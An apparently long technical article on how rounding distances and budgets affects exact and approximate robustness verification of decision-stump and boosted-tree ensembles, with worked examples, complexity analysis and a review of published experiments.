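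This way of rounding is well known in integer programming, the search for the best solution in whole numbers. Aliev and Letchford (2013), in *Iterated Chvátal-Gomory Cuts and the Geometry of Numbers*, describe how Ralph Gomory rounded down every coefficient in a constraint, along with the limit on the other side, and obtained a constraint that every non-negative whole-number solution still satisfies. Eisenbrand and Rothvoss (2025), in *A parameterized linear formulation of the integer hull*, state that if the coefficients are whole numbers, rounding down the limit, which here is the budget, loses no whole-number solution. Both steps apply to the verifier because its unknowns are all 0 or 1.

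Integer programmers add the rounded constraint to the original constraints to remove fractional solutions. The verifier instead replaces the original budget constraint with the rounded one, which allows some combinations that the original excluded. These are the combinations that can cause false alarms.

#### When rounding the budget up is useful

Rounding up is still useful if the computer may have made a small error in calculating k^p/s. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 0.29 × 100 gives 28.999999999999996. Rounding this up gives the correct budget of 29 steps, but rounding it down gives 28. With a budget of 28, the verifier would miss an attack with two L1 distances of 0.14 and 0.15, which add up to exactly 0.29 and count as 14 + 15 = 29 steps.

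Rounding the computed value of k^p/s up gives at least the correct ⌊k^p/s⌋, as long as the computed value is less than one step too low. But it can make the budget one step larger than it needs to be. For example, under L2, a budget of 0.1 has a square of 0.01, which is exactly 10 steps of 0.001. Double-precision arithmetic gives 10.000000000000002, which rounds up to 11. A program can get the correct number of steps by storing the budget and the unit as exact fractions and rounding the result down. The costs can still contain arithmetic errors.

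### The band in other norms

For L1, cost and distance are the same, so the narrower band runs from k to k + rs. For other finite norms, the top of the band is at a distance of

(k^p + rs)^(1/p).

The same unit can therefore have very different effects under different norms. With a budget of 0.1, a unit of 0.01 and three attacked trees, the L1 band ends at 0.13. The L2 band ends at √(0.01 + 0.03) = 0.2, twice the budget, because one unit is as large as the entire squared budget of 0.01.

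Small changes are also more likely to round down to zero under L2, because the distance is squared before rounding. With a unit of 0.001, a leaf's squared distance rounds down to zero if the distance is below about 0.032, which is almost a third of the budget of 0.1. Switching from L1 to L2 with the same unit may therefore produce many more false alarms for the same model.

A developer can choose the rounding unit based on the largest acceptable error. Let m be the number of trees, and suppose the developer wants every combination that fits into the table to have a true cost below (1 + ε)k^p for a small ε. The attacker can flip at most m trees, so a unit of s = εk^p/m is small enough. The scaled budget is then m/ε, and the running time is polynomial in the size of the model and 1/ε. The NP-hardness proofs do not rule out this running time, because the verifier may give the wrong answer about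 inputs just outside the budget.

The corresponding problem in knapsack theory is to find a set of items that is worth at least as much as the best set of weight t, but may weigh up to (1 + ε)t. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Weakly Approximating Knapsack in Subquadratic Time*, report that for n items the best algorithms take time of order n + (1/ε)², apart from logarithmic factors. Lowering the exponent below 2 for this problem would refute a conjecture about how quickly a computer can merge the tables of two groups of items. They reduce it to 7/4 by also allowing an error in the value. Their method rounds some groups of items more coarsely than others, which is acceptable when the best solution uses only a few items from the coarse groups. The error depends on how many rounded items are in the solution, just as the width of the false-alarm band depends on r.

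These results are for the standard knapsack problem, without the rule that the attacker can choose only one leaf per tree. The faster algorithm is also randomised and succeeds only with high probability, so a verifier built on it could occasionally miss an attack and would not be strictly sound.

### A smaller unit usually helps

Rounding down to an extra decimal place never creates a new false alarm. Rounding a distance down to thousandths and then to hundredths gives the same result as rounding it directly to hundredths. Any combination that fits in the table for a unit of 0.001 therefore also fits in the table for 0.01. The same is true whenever the larger unit is a whole multiple of the smaller one.

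For other pairs of units, the larger one can give the better answer. With the same three attacks at 0.0349 and an L1 budget of 0.1, a unit of 0.01 causes a false alarm. With a unit of 0.034, each attack counts as 1 step, for a total of 3. The budget is 2.94 steps, which rounds down to 2, so the verifier certifies the input. The larger unit gives the better answer because it is just below 0.0349, so rounding removes very little from each distance. Rounding the budget up to 3 would have caused a false alarm with this unit too.

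A verifier could therefore try several units and certify the input if any of them allows it to, since no unit on its own can make it miss an attack. Integer programmers do something similar when they multiply a constraint by different numbers before rounding it. Aliev and Letchford compared six rules for choosing the multiplier on 45 small random problems. On average, a single rounded constraint removed about 8% of the gap between the best fractional solution and the best whole-number solution without a multiplier, and about 20% with the two best rules. The experiment did not involve classifiers, so it provides little evidence of how many false alarms a second unit would remove in practice.

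### Why rounding to the nearest unit is unsafe

Rounding each distance to the nearest multiple of the unit can miss a real attack, because it increases some distances and can push the attack over the budget. The error per leaf is at most half a unit, compared with almost a whole unit when rounding down, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

Suppose an L1 attacker with a budget of 0.1 has to flip six trees, each at a distance of 0.016. The total distance is 0.096, so the attack is within budget. With a unit of 0.01, the budget is 10 steps, and rounding to the nearest multiple turns each distance into 2 steps. The total is then 12 steps, so the verifier certifies the input as robust even though the attack works. Rounding down turns each distance into 1 step, for a total of 6, and the verifier finds the attack.

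| Attack | True total | Within the budget of 0.1? | Unit | Budget in steps | Rounded down | Rounded to nearest | Rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| three at 0.0349 | 0.1047 | no | 0.01 | 10 | 9, false alarm | 9, false alarm | 12, correct |
| three at 0.0349 | 0.1047 | no | 0.001 | 100 | 102, correct | 105, correct | 105, correct |
| six at 0.016 | 0.096 | yes | 0.01 | 10 | 6, correct | 12, missed attack | 12, missed attack |
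| six at 0.016 | 0.096 | yes | 0.001 | 100 | 96, correct | 96, correct | 96, correct |

As the first row shows, rounding to the nearest unit can also cause false alarms, so it combines both kinds of error.

The verifier can miss attacks that cost well below the budget. Rounding can raise each cost by up to half a unit, so the verifier can miss an attack on r trees if its true cost is above k^p − rs/2. For example, an attack on eleven trees at 0.006 each costs 0.066, about two thirds of the budget. With a unit of 0.01, those costs round to a total of 11 steps, which exceeds the budget, so the verifier misses the attack. A smaller unit makes such cases rarer but does not rule them out.

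Adding half a step to the budget for each of the m trees would make nearest rounding safe, but the verifier could then accept combinations with a true cost of up to k^p + (m + r)s/2. The limit for rounding down is k^p + rs, which is never higher because r is at most m. The larger budget would also need a larger table, so there is no reason to prefer nearest rounding to rounding down.

### Checking an alarm

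When the rounded table indicates an attack, the verifier can work backwards through it to find the chosen leaves and then add up their exact distances. If the total is within the budget, the attack is real and the input is not robust. This check takes far less time than filling in the table.

A verifier that uses rounded costs has to check an attack's cost as well as whether it changes the prediction. Calzavara and colleagues describe a basic version of their verifier that builds the best attack and checks whether it changes the prediction. That check is enough when costs are exact. When costs are rounded, an over-budget attack can also pass it, because the attack does change the prediction.

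If the exact total distance is over the budget, the input may still not be robust. Suppose the attacker needs a gain of 1.0 and has an L1 budget of 0.1. Three trees each have a leaf with a distance of 0.0349 and a gain of 0.4, and a fourth has a leaf with a distance of 0.095 and a gain of 1.0. Rounded down to a unit of 0.01, the first three leaves take 9 steps together, and the fourth takes 9 steps on its own. The table keeps only the larger gain, 1.2 from the first three leaves, but their exact distance is 0.1047, which is over the budget. If the verifier rejected that combination and certified the input, it would miss the real attack on the fourth tree, which the table discarded. With a unit of 0.001, the first three leaves no longer fit within the budget, and the verifier finds the attack on the fourth tree.

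The verifier can also fill in a second table, rounding costs up and the budget down. Any combination that fits into this table has a true cost of at most k^p, so every attack in it is real. The input is robust if the first table contains no successful attack, and not robust if the second table contains one. Otherwise, that precision is too coarse to decide. For the six attacks at 0.016, a unit of 0.01 is too coarse because the total is 6 steps in the first table and 12 in the second. A unit of 0.001 is fine enough to decide, with 96 steps in both tables.

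### The budget grid for decision stumps

Wang and colleagues had already used safe rounding in 2020, in their verifier for ensembles of decision stumps. Their rule is nearly the same as the one for large-spread ensembles, though it looks different.

Wang and colleagues' table has a row for each feature instead of each tree, and records the lowest score the attacker can force on an input of the positive class. The attacker uses some amount δ of the remaining budget on the next feature and keeps the rest for the others. Without rounding, δ could be any real number, so the verifier would have to consider infinitely many possibilities. Wang and colleagues therefore consider only values of δ that are multiples of a chosen precision, which serves as the rounding unit s.

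Let C(b, j) be the lowest total score that the stumps on feature j can give if the attacker changes that feature by less than b × s. Let D(a, j) be the lower bound on the score from the first j features at budget level a. The recurrence is

D(a, j + 1) is the smallest value of D(a − b + 1, j) + C(b, j + 1) for b from 1 to a.

The levels run from 1 to P, where P is the smallest whole number for which P × s is greater than the budget k. For an input with d features, the final answer is D(P, d). If it is still positive, the input is robust.

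One might expect a − b instead of a − b + 1, because the attacker has used a change of up to b steps. But the change may be smaller than b whole steps. If b is the lowest level that allows it, the change is at least (b − 1) × s and less than b × s. Charging b steps would therefore overestimate the cost and could hide an attack. The "+ 1" reduces the charge to b − 1, the number of whole steps that the change certainly contains. With a unit of 0.01, this works out as follows:

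| Change to the feature | Lowest b that allows it | Steps charged (b − 1) | Change divided by s, rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.009 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.016 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| exactly 0.02 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.0349 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The last two columns are always equal, so the recurrence rounds each distance down, and a change smaller than one step uses none of the budget. Without the "+ 1", even a feature the attacker doesn't change would use up a step, because b starts at 1. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, a budget of 0.3 and a unit of 0.005, the recurrence would use up all 61 budget levels long before the last pixel.

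Wang and colleagues describe the final level as the budget rounded up to the grid. In effect, however, it is the budget rounded down. The attacker starts at level P and cannot go below level 1, so the total charge is at most P − 1. Since P is the smallest number with P × s > k, P − 1 is ⌊k/s⌋. The verifier therefore accepts a combination of changes exactly when

⌊δ1/s⌋ + … + ⌊δd/s⌋ ≤ ⌊k/s⌋,

where δj is the size of the change to feature j. This is the L1 rule with both the costs and the budget rounded down. With a budget of 0.1 and a unit of 0.01, P is 11 and the attacker has 10 steps to spend. The six changes of 0.016 use 6 steps, and the three changes of 0.0349 use 9, so the stump verifier finds the first attack and raises a false alarm on the second.

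The stump and tree verifiers still differ on attacks that change a single feature. The stump verifier does not remove changes that exceed the budget on their own. With a budget of 0.1, it rounds a change of 0.105 down to 10 steps and counts it as within the budget. The tree verifier would discard the corresponding leaf before rounding.

When Wang and colleagues adapt the recurrence for training, they let a change be at most b × s instead of strictly less. A change of exactly 0.02 then counts as 1 step instead of 2, and one of exactly 0.01 counts as 0. This still misses no attacks, because it can only lower the number of steps a change uses. It could cause extra false alarms if the inputs and thresholds lie on the same grid as the verifier's steps, because the attacker could then change any number of features by one step without using any of the budget.

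The printed recurrence subtracts plain distances from the budget, which is correct only for L1. An L2 attacker with a budget of 0.1 can change one feature by 0.06 and another by 0.08, because √(0.0036 + 0.0064) = 0.1. These changes add up to 0.14, so a verifier using the printed recurrence for L2 could miss the attack. For L2, the verifier has to subtract squared distances from the squared budget and round the squares down.

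The false-alarm bands varied considerably in width in Wang and colleagues' L1 experiments. Each ensemble had 20 stumps, so an attacker had at most 20 useful features to change. For Fashion-MNIST pictures of shoes, the budget was 0.1 and the unit 0.005, so the band ended at 0.1 + 20 × 0.005 = 0.2, twice the budget. For a diabetes dataset with only 8 features, the budget was 0.05 and the unit 0.0002, so the band ended at 0.05 + 8 × 0.0002 = 0.0516, about 3% above the budget. An attack near the top of the band would have to change all 20 features, or all 8 for the diabetes data, and lose almost a full unit to rounding on each. The measured error rates were very close to the exact ones.

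## How precision sets the size of the computation

A smaller rounding unit narrows the false-alarm band but widens the verifier's table. Each extra decimal digit multiplies the number of columns by ten, which is why Calzavara and colleagues warn that the scaled budget "may grow very fast".

For an ensemble of 100 trees with 32 leaves each, each column of the table needs up to 100 × 32 = 3,200 updates, each comparing one leaf with the best choice so far. With an L1 budget of 0.1, rounding to two decimal places makes the budget 10 units, and the table takes up to about 32,000 updates. Rounding to six decimal places makes it 100,000 units, and the table takes up to about 320 million updates. The actual counts are usually lower because the verifier skips leaves that are out of reach or have no positive gain.

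At a billion updates per second, keeping six digits would take about a third of a second per input, eight digits 32 seconds and ten digits almost an hour. Keeping every digit is infeasible because a computer that stores a threshold of 0.1 in double precision stores a nearby number with 55 decimal places, so an exact decimal table could need around 10^54 columns. Developers can avoid such long numbers by restricting features to a coarse grid, but otherwise they have to round.

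Precision affects stump ensembles in much the same way. Wang and colleagues give a running time of order P × d + T when few stumps share a feature, where P is the number of budget levels, d the number of features and T the number of stumps. Their L1 experiments used coarse units, dividing the budget into 20 to 250 steps.

### Why L2 needs more digits

With a unit of 0.001, a budget of 0.1 is 100 units under L1 but only 10 under L2, where the budget is squared to 0.01. Under L2, changes smaller than about 0.032 use none of the budget because their squares round down to zero.

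For only changes smaller than t to count as zero, the unit must be t^p, which makes the scaled budget (k/t)^p. With k = 0.1 and t = 0.001, the scaled budget is 100 units for L1, 10,000 for L2 and a million for L3. The following table shows both norms for a budget of 0.1 and the same 100 trees.

| Decimal digits | L1 budget in units | L1 updates | L1 changes that are free | L2 budget in units | L2 updates | L2 changes that are free |
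|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 32,000 | below 0.01 | 1 | 3,200 | below 0.1 |
| 3 | 100 | 320,000 | below 0.001 | 10 | 32,000 | below 0.032 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 3.2 million | below 0.0001 | 100 | 320,000 | below 0.01 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 32 million | below 0.00001 | 1,000 | 3.2 million | below 0.0032 |
| 6 | 100,000 | 320 million | below 0.000001 | 10,000 | 32 million | below 0.001 |

The difference between L1 and L2 is larger for small budgets. In one comparison, Calzavara and colleagues used budgets as low as 0.0002 for both norms on their web spam data. Six digits would divide an L1 budget of 0.0002 into 200 units. For L2, the squared budget is 0.00000004, or 0.04 of a unit at six digits, so the squared distance to every leaf within the attacker's reach would round to zero. The verifier would need ten digits to divide the squared budget into 400 units.

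### Choosing the unit from a tolerance

The same number of digits can be generous for one budget and useless for another, so it is easier to start from the error that the user can accept. If h is the largest acceptable overshoot, as a fraction of the budget's p-th power, the unit from the previous section is s = h × k^p/m for m trees, and the scaled budget is m/h. This number does not depend on the budget, the norm or the number of digits in the costs. False alarms can then occur only when the minimal adversarial distance is between k and (1 + h)^(1/p) × k. With 100 trees of 32 leaves and a budget of 0.1, this gives:

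| Tolerance h | Budget in units | Table updates | Highest distance for an L1 false alarm | Highest distance for an L2 false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 3.2 million | 0.11 | 0.1049 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 32 million | 0.101 | 0.1005 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 320 million | 0.1001 | 0.10005 |

L2 is now slightly easier than L1. A 1% error in an L2 distance is about a 2% error in its square, so a user who can accept distances up to 1% over the budget can set h to 2.01% and needs only about 5,000 units, half as many as for L1. With this setting, changes below about 0.0014 count as zero. Even 100 changes of that size, one in each tree, have an L2 distance of only 0.014, well within a budget of 0.1, whereas under L1 they would add up to 0.14 and exceed it.

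The total work is of order m² × L / h, where L is the number of leaves per tree. Doubling the number of trees quadruples the work, because the table needs twice as many rows and columns. The verifier can reduce m by counting only trees that have a useful leaf within the budget, since no other tree can add rounding error. If only 12 of the 100 trees have such a leaf for a particular input, a tolerance of 1% needs 1,200 units and at most about 460,000 updates, about 70 times fewer than before.

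Other algorithms for the standard knapsack problem depend less on the budget. In their knapsack paper, Chen and colleagues report that the best exact ones take time of order n + w², apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of items and w is the largest weight. For 3,200 leaves with weights of at most 1,000 units and a budget of 100,000 units, that is about a million steps instead of 320 million. These algorithms do not enforce the rule of one leaf per tree, so a verifier for trees could not use them unchanged.

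### Dual approximation

Relaxing a limit slightly to make a problem easier is an established technique in the theory of algorithms. Hochbaum and Shmoys (1987) named it dual approximation in *Using Dual Approximation Algorithms for Scheduling Problems*. A dual approximation algorithm may exceed a constraint by a limited amount, but its solution is at least as good as the best one that satisfies every constraint. An ordinary approximation algorithm satisfies every constraint but may return a somewhat worse solution. The rounded table gives a dual approximation because its final gain is never below the true maximum, and the attack that produces this gain uses a budget of less than (1 + h)k^p.

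Hochbaum and Shmoys' main example is packing pieces of different sizes into as few bins as possible, each with a capacity of 1. They set aside all pieces no larger than a small ε, so a bin has room for at most 1/ε of the others. They round each remaining size down by at most ε². The best packing of the original pieces still fits after rounding, so the number of bins needed cannot rise. Restoring the true sizes makes each bin overflow by at most ε² × 1/ε = ε. The same calculation applies to the verifier, where up to m leaves each lose less than h × k^p/m.

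They credit E. L. Lawler with an earlier version of the idea for the knapsack problem. In his example, a manager chooses projects with firm profits but flexible limits on resources. An attacker's budget is usually flexible too, because nobody knows to within 1% what real attackers can do. Calzavara and colleagues, for example, chose budgets that earlier papers had used, or that reduced robustness by similar amounts on different datasets. A user who treats 0.1 as a rough figure loses little if the verifier sometimes guards against 0.101 instead.

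Hochbaum and Shmoys also show how to use a dual approximation algorithm inside a binary search, which here estimates the minimal adversarial distance. If the verifier certifies an input for a budget b, the distance is greater than b. If it does not certify the input, the distance is less than (1 + h)^(1/p) × b. Ten steps reduce the range of possible budgets about a thousandfold, and the remaining uncertainty comes mostly from h. For a large-spread ensemble, the search must stay at or below the budget for which the developer trained the model.

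### Which inputs are hard

For any fixed tolerance, the verifier runs in polynomial time and can err only on inputs for which the smallest successful attack exceeds the budget by a tiny fraction. The NP-hardness of exact verification therefore comes from these inputs.

The subset-sum construction in Calzavara and colleagues' hardness proof produces such inputs. With the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and a target of 7, the budget is 7 and any successful attack needs at least 7.5. The margin is about 7%, so a table with 42 units is enough to certify the input. With 50-digit numbers, the margin can be less than one part in 10^49, too small for any practical table to resolve.

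Bin packing is harder. Hochbaum and Shmoys' general scheme takes time of order (n/ε)^(1/ε²) for n pieces, so a tolerance of 1% makes the exponent 10,000. The scheduling problem they apply it to is strongly NP-complete, meaning it remains hard even when all the numbers are small. Unless P = NP, no approximation scheme for that problem can run in time polynomial in 1/ε, a limit that does not apply to verifying large-spread ensembles.

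*Typical Properties of Winners and Losers in Discrete Optimization* (Beier and Vöcking, 2004) studies how often near-ties occur in problems where some of the numbers are partly random. In the paper, a loser is a solution that would beat the best permitted solution but breaks a constraint. For the verifier, losers are over-budget attacks with a larger gain than any attack within the budget. If there are n yes-or-no choices and the probability density of each cost is at most φ, then with probability at least 1 − ε every loser exceeds the limit by at least ε/(φn²). The number of digits needed to separate losers from permitted solutions therefore grows only logarithmically with n.

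This result is reassuring in theory, but the gap it guarantees is small. For 100 stumps whose L1 costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, the guaranteed gap is only 0.0000001, with 99% probability. Guaranteeing that a table can resolve a gap that small takes about 100 million columns. Typical gaps may be much larger, and the verifier's task is easier than finding the best attack, because it only has to determine whether any attack within the budget changes the prediction.

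The theorem also assumes that the costs are independent of each other and of the gains. Leaves of the same tree often share features, so their costs are not independent. If each item's value equals its weight, the gaps can be exponentially small even for random numbers. The gains and costs in Calzavara and colleagues' hardness proof are almost equal. Ordinary training does not tie a leaf's gain to its distance from a particular input, so such cases are probably rare in practice.

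### Removing false alarms

A verifier can follow up an alarm in three ways. It can add up the exact distances for the attack found in the table, fill in a second table with distances rounded up and the budget rounded down, or repeat the process with a smaller rounding unit. These work together in the following example, where the attacker has an L1 budget of 0.1 and needs a gain of 1.3, and four trees have one useful leaf each.

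| Tree | Distance to the leaf | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0268 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.0359 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.0385 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.0472 | 0.6 |

Two trees give a gain of at most 1.1, so the attacker needs at least three. Of the sets of three, trees 1, 2 and 3 have the smallest total distance, 0.1012. This exceeds the budget by 1.2%, so the input is robust.

| Unit | Budget in units | Best gain, costs rounded down | Exact distance of that attack | Best gain, costs rounded up | Result |
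|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 1.55, from trees 1, 3 and 4 | 0.1125 | 1.1 | undecided |
| 0.001 | 100 | 1.35, from trees 1, 2 and 3 | 0.1012 | 1.1 | undecided |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1.1, from trees 1 and 4 | 0.074 | not needed | robust |

With a unit of 0.01, trees 1, 3 and 4 take 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 steps, so the first table contains a possible attack. The exact distance of this attack is over the budget, but that alone does not prove the input is robust. With distances rounded up, any three trees take at least 11 steps, which exceeds the budget. The second table therefore contains no successful attack, and the input remains undecided.

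A unit of 0.001 removes the first attack, but trees 1, 2 and 3 still fit within the budget, with 26 + 35 + 38 = 99 steps. The verifier certifies the input only with a unit of 0.0001, because the three trees then take 1,012 steps, more than the budget of 1,000.

If the budget were 0.102, the attack on trees 1, 2 and 3 would be real, because its exact distance is 0.1012. The unit of 0.01 would again leave the input undecided. With a unit of 0.001, the attack would appear in the first table, and its exact distance would confirm that the input is not robust.

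#### Why the verifier needs all three checks

The second table helps when an over-budget attack hides a real one, as three leaves at distance 0.0349 hid a single leaf at 0.095 in the previous section. With a unit of 0.01, the three leaves take 12 steps in the second table and the single leaf takes 10. Only the single leaf fits the budget, so the verifier finds the real attack without a smaller unit.

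Adding up exact distances is better when an attack uses the whole budget. Suppose an attacker with a budget of 0.1 needs three leaves, each at a distance of exactly one thirtieth. The distances add up to exactly 0.1, so the attack is real. Rounding them up gives a total of 12 steps against a budget of 10, then 102 against 100, then 1,002 against 1,000, and no number of decimal digits makes them fit. The first table finds the attack, and adding up the distances as exact fractions confirms it.

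With a tolerance of h, the two tables together decide every input whose minimal adversarial distance, raised to the p-th power, is at most (1 − h)k^p or at least (1 + h)k^p. In the first case, rounding up cannot push the closest attack over the budget. The tables leave undecided only inputs whose minimal distance is close to the budget, and the check with unrounded distances settles some of those.

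#### What existing tools do

Rounding costs down comes from the published verifiers, but the exact-cost check is an addition to Calzavara and colleagues' basic algorithm, which builds an attack. Their tool, CARVE-GBM, implements their faster algorithm, which compares the final gain with the threshold and does not build an attack. The check needs extra memory because a program must record the leaf it chose for every table entry to recover the attack. A program that finds only the largest gain can keep two rows of the table at a time. For 100 trees and 100,000 columns, the record of leaves takes about 10 megabytes at one byte per entry.

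The second table and the repeated runs follow from the rounding inequalities and adapt a method from general optimisation. Beier and Vöcking increase the accuracy of the numbers until the best solution is certain. Roughgarden (2017) explains a version of this method in the lecture notes *Smoothed Complexity and Pseudopolynomial-Time Algorithms*. The algorithm starts with the first binary digit of each item's value and finds the best solution for these rounded values. It then solves the problem again with the unseen digits set as unfavourably as possible for that solution. If the solution is still the best, the algorithm stops, and otherwise it adds another digit. Roughgarden rounds values rather than weights, but notes that the analysis extends to constraints, such as the verifier's budget.

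#### The cost of repeated runs

Starting with a coarse unit adds little work even for inputs that need a fine one. Tables with 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 columns have 111,110 columns in total, 11% more than the last table alone. Filling in a second table at every stage would double the work, but the verifier can skip it whenever the first table certifies the input or leads to an attack that is within the budget when measured without rounding.

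Most of the saving comes from inputs that never reach the finer tables. Suppose 1,000 inputs go through a table of 1,000 columns and 20 remain undecided. Running only those 20 through a table of 100,000 columns brings the total to 3 million columns, compared with 100 million if every input used the finer table. Even with two tables at each stage, the total is 6 million.

Since there are finitely many combinations of leaves, a small enough unit excludes every over-budget attack. The process therefore always ends with exact arithmetic, but inputs like those in the hardness proofs could require an impractically large table. A practical verifier needs a limit on the number of columns, and it must not certify any input still undecided at that limit.

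## False alarms and running times in experiments

The number of false alarms a verifier raises depends on how many test inputs have their nearest attack in the false-alarm band and on how much rounding reduces each attack's computed distance. Wang and colleagues measured false alarms in 2020 by running their rounded stump verifier and an exact MILP solver on the same models.

### Rounded and exact verification of stumps

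The experiment used five two-class datasets, an ensemble of 20 stumps for each dataset, and an L1 attacker. The verified error is 100% minus the verified accuracy.

| Dataset | Budget | Rounding unit | Exact error | Rounded error | Exact time per input | Rounded time per input | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.01 | 10.94% | 10.94% | 0.030 s | 0.00025 s | 120 times |
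| Diabetes | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 35.06% | 35.06% | 0.017 s | 0.0004 s | 40 times |
| Fashion-MNIST shoes | 0.1 | 0.005 | 10.45% | 10.55% | 0.105 s | 0.0013 s | 81 times |
| MNIST, 1 or 5 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 3.30% | 3.35% | 0.11 s | 0.0013 s | 71 times |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 9.64% | 9.69% | 0.099 s | 0.0012 s | 82 times |

Rounding made no difference on the two medical datasets and added at most 0.1 percentage points on the image datasets. The standard test sets contain about 2,000 images for each of these pairs of classes, so the verifier raised about two false alarms on shoes and one on each pair of digits.

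That is very few, given that the false-alarm band for shoes extends to twice the budget. One reason is that Wang and colleagues trained the models to resist L-infinity attacks with the same budget. An L-infinity attacker can change every feature by the full budget at once. At worst, rounding means that no change counts against the budget, which makes the L1 attacker almost identical to this L-infinity attacker. A model's L-infinity error is therefore a practical ceiling on its rounded L1 error, whatever the unit.

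For breast cancer and diabetes, the L-infinity errors were also 10.94% and 35.06%, which left essentially no room for false alarms. For shoes, the L-infinity error was 11.35%, which left room for about 18 false alarms, and rounding caused two. For the digits 1 and 5, the L-infinity error was 4.09%, which left room for about 16, and rounding caused one. The published L-infinity error for the digits 2 and 6 is 8.63%, lower than the exact L1 error of 9.64%. A single model can't have both errors, so one of the figures must be wrong or belong to a different model.

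The experiment was therefore an easy test for rounding. It also used only one unit per dataset, so it doesn't show how quickly false alarms increase as the unit grows.

The speed-ups are large, but the exact solver needed only about a tenth of a second per input on models this small. A user who wants to verify 2,000 images once can wait three or four minutes. Speed matters more during training, when the verifier has to run on every training example each time the ensemble gets a new stump.

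### False alarms from grouping trees

Wang and colleagues ran a second experiment on the same five datasets with ensembles of 20 trees. On four datasets, the approximate verifier gave the same error as the exact solver. On the fifth, digits 2 and 6, it gave 8.80% instead of 8.60%. It was 2 to 8 times faster than the exact solver.

Rounding does not cause this gap. The tree verifier, which extends a method by Chen and colleagues, first discards leaves that no permitted input can reach. It then divides the trees into groups of three and, within each group, looks for combinations of leaves that a single permitted input could reach. The worst combination gives a bound for the group. The verifier can then treat each group as one large tree and merge the groups again, which it did once in this experiment. Finally, it adds up the worst scores of the remaining groups.

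The sum of the groups' worst cases can correspond to an attack that no input achieves. One group's worst case may require raising a feature that another's requires lowering, and each group can use the entire budget. Larger groups would remove these false alarms, but the number of combinations grows quickly with group size. Using a smaller rounding unit would not remove them.

### What verified error includes

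Verified error is an upper bound on the true error under attack because it adds false alarms to ordinary mistakes and inputs that an attacker can really break. Wang and colleagues also report each model's ordinary error, so it is possible to separate the three parts:

| Dataset | Ordinary mistakes | Real attacks | False alarms | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.37% | 6.57% | 0 | 10.94% |
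| Diabetes | 29.2% | 5.9% | 0 | 35.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST shoes | 7.50% | 2.95% | 0.10% | 10.55% |
| MNIST, 1 or 5 | 1.68% | 1.62% | 0.05% | 3.35% |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 4.52% | 5.12% | 0.05% | 9.69% |

A verified error can be high even when the verifier raises no false alarms. Wang and colleagues also tested the stump ensembles against an L0 attacker who could change a single feature. Their method for this test needs no rounding and is exact, so every failure is either an ordinary mistake or a real attack. The verified error was 95.62% for breast cancer and 100% for diabetes.

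Most experiments have no exact result to compare with, but the model's ordinary accuracy still limits how many false alarms there can be, because a false alarm can only occur on an input that the model classifies correctly. If a model is 97% accurate and the verifier certifies 94% of inputs, at most 3% of inputs are false alarms.

### Large-spread boosted ensembles

Calzavara and colleagues tested larger models on three tasks: telling T-shirts from dresses in Fashion-MNIST, telling 2s from 6s in MNIST, and detecting web spam. They trained ordinary boosted ensembles with up to 500 trees and compared them with large-spread ones. For L1 attackers, they verified the ordinary ensembles with an exact MILP solver and the large-spread ones with CARVE-GBM.

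| Dataset | L1 budget | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Verified robustness, ordinary | Verified robustness, large-spread | MILP, 500 inputs | CARVE-GBM, 500 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.05 | 97% | 97% | 87% | 89% | 74 s | 8 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 97% | 96% | 81% | 83% | 37 s | 4 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.15 | 97% | 96% | 72% | 66% | 39 s | 4 s |
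| MNIST | 0.05 | 99% | 99% | 82–92% | 99% | 157 s | 8 s |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99% | 99% | 82–90% | 96% | 42 s | 3 s |
| MNIST | 0.15 | 99% | 99% | 80–88% | 84% | 46 s | 4 s |
| Web spam | 0.002 | 99% | 97% | no estimate | 95% | 278 s | 5 s |
| Web spam | 0.003 | 99% | 96% | no estimate | 93% | 179 s | 4 s |
| Web spam | 0.004 | 99% | 96% | no estimate | 89% | 424 s | 5 s |

CARVE-GBM was 9 to 85 times faster than the solver. The speedup comes from both a faster algorithm and an easier model, because CARVE-GBM ran on large-spread ensembles and the solver ran on ordinary ones. For the timing runs, Calzavara and colleagues trained new ordinary ensembles with the same numbers of trees and nodes as the large-spread ones, so the solver's times are not for the ordinary models whose accuracy appears in the table. Each budget has its own large-spread ensemble, which is why a larger budget sometimes takes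 less time.

A separate test on Fashion-MNIST limited trees to 32 leaves and increased the ensemble to 125 trees. CARVE-GBM's speed-up over the exact verifiers grew from about 10 times to more than 400 times across the three norms tested. The true speed-up may be larger, because the exact verifiers had a limit of 30 seconds per input. CARVE-GBM took less than a second per input throughout.

#### The missing precision

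The paper describes the L1 robustness figures as exact, but doesn't give their precision in the main text or the appendices, or measure how false alarms change with precision. Distances computed from pixel values and learned thresholds rarely have only a few decimal places, so the L1 runs probably involved some rounding. The running times suggest the tables were small. L1 verification took 3 to 8 seconds for 500 inputs, about the same as L-infinity verification, which needs no table.

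Rounding can have caused false alarms on at most the share of inputs given by the difference between accuracy and verified robustness. For MNIST with a budget of 0.05, both figures are 99%, so there were almost no false alarms. For web spam, false alarms could account for at most 2 to 7 percentage points, depending on the budget. For Fashion-MNIST with a budget of 0.15, the difference is 30 points, so false alarms could have been much more common.

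That last result is also one of the few in which the large-spread ensemble did worse than the ordinary one, at 66% against 72%. Calzavara and colleagues attribute such cases to the smaller size of the large-spread models. False alarms could also contribute, because the 72% comes from an exact solver and the 66% may come from rounded costs. Rerunning the verifier with a smaller unit would show whether they do.

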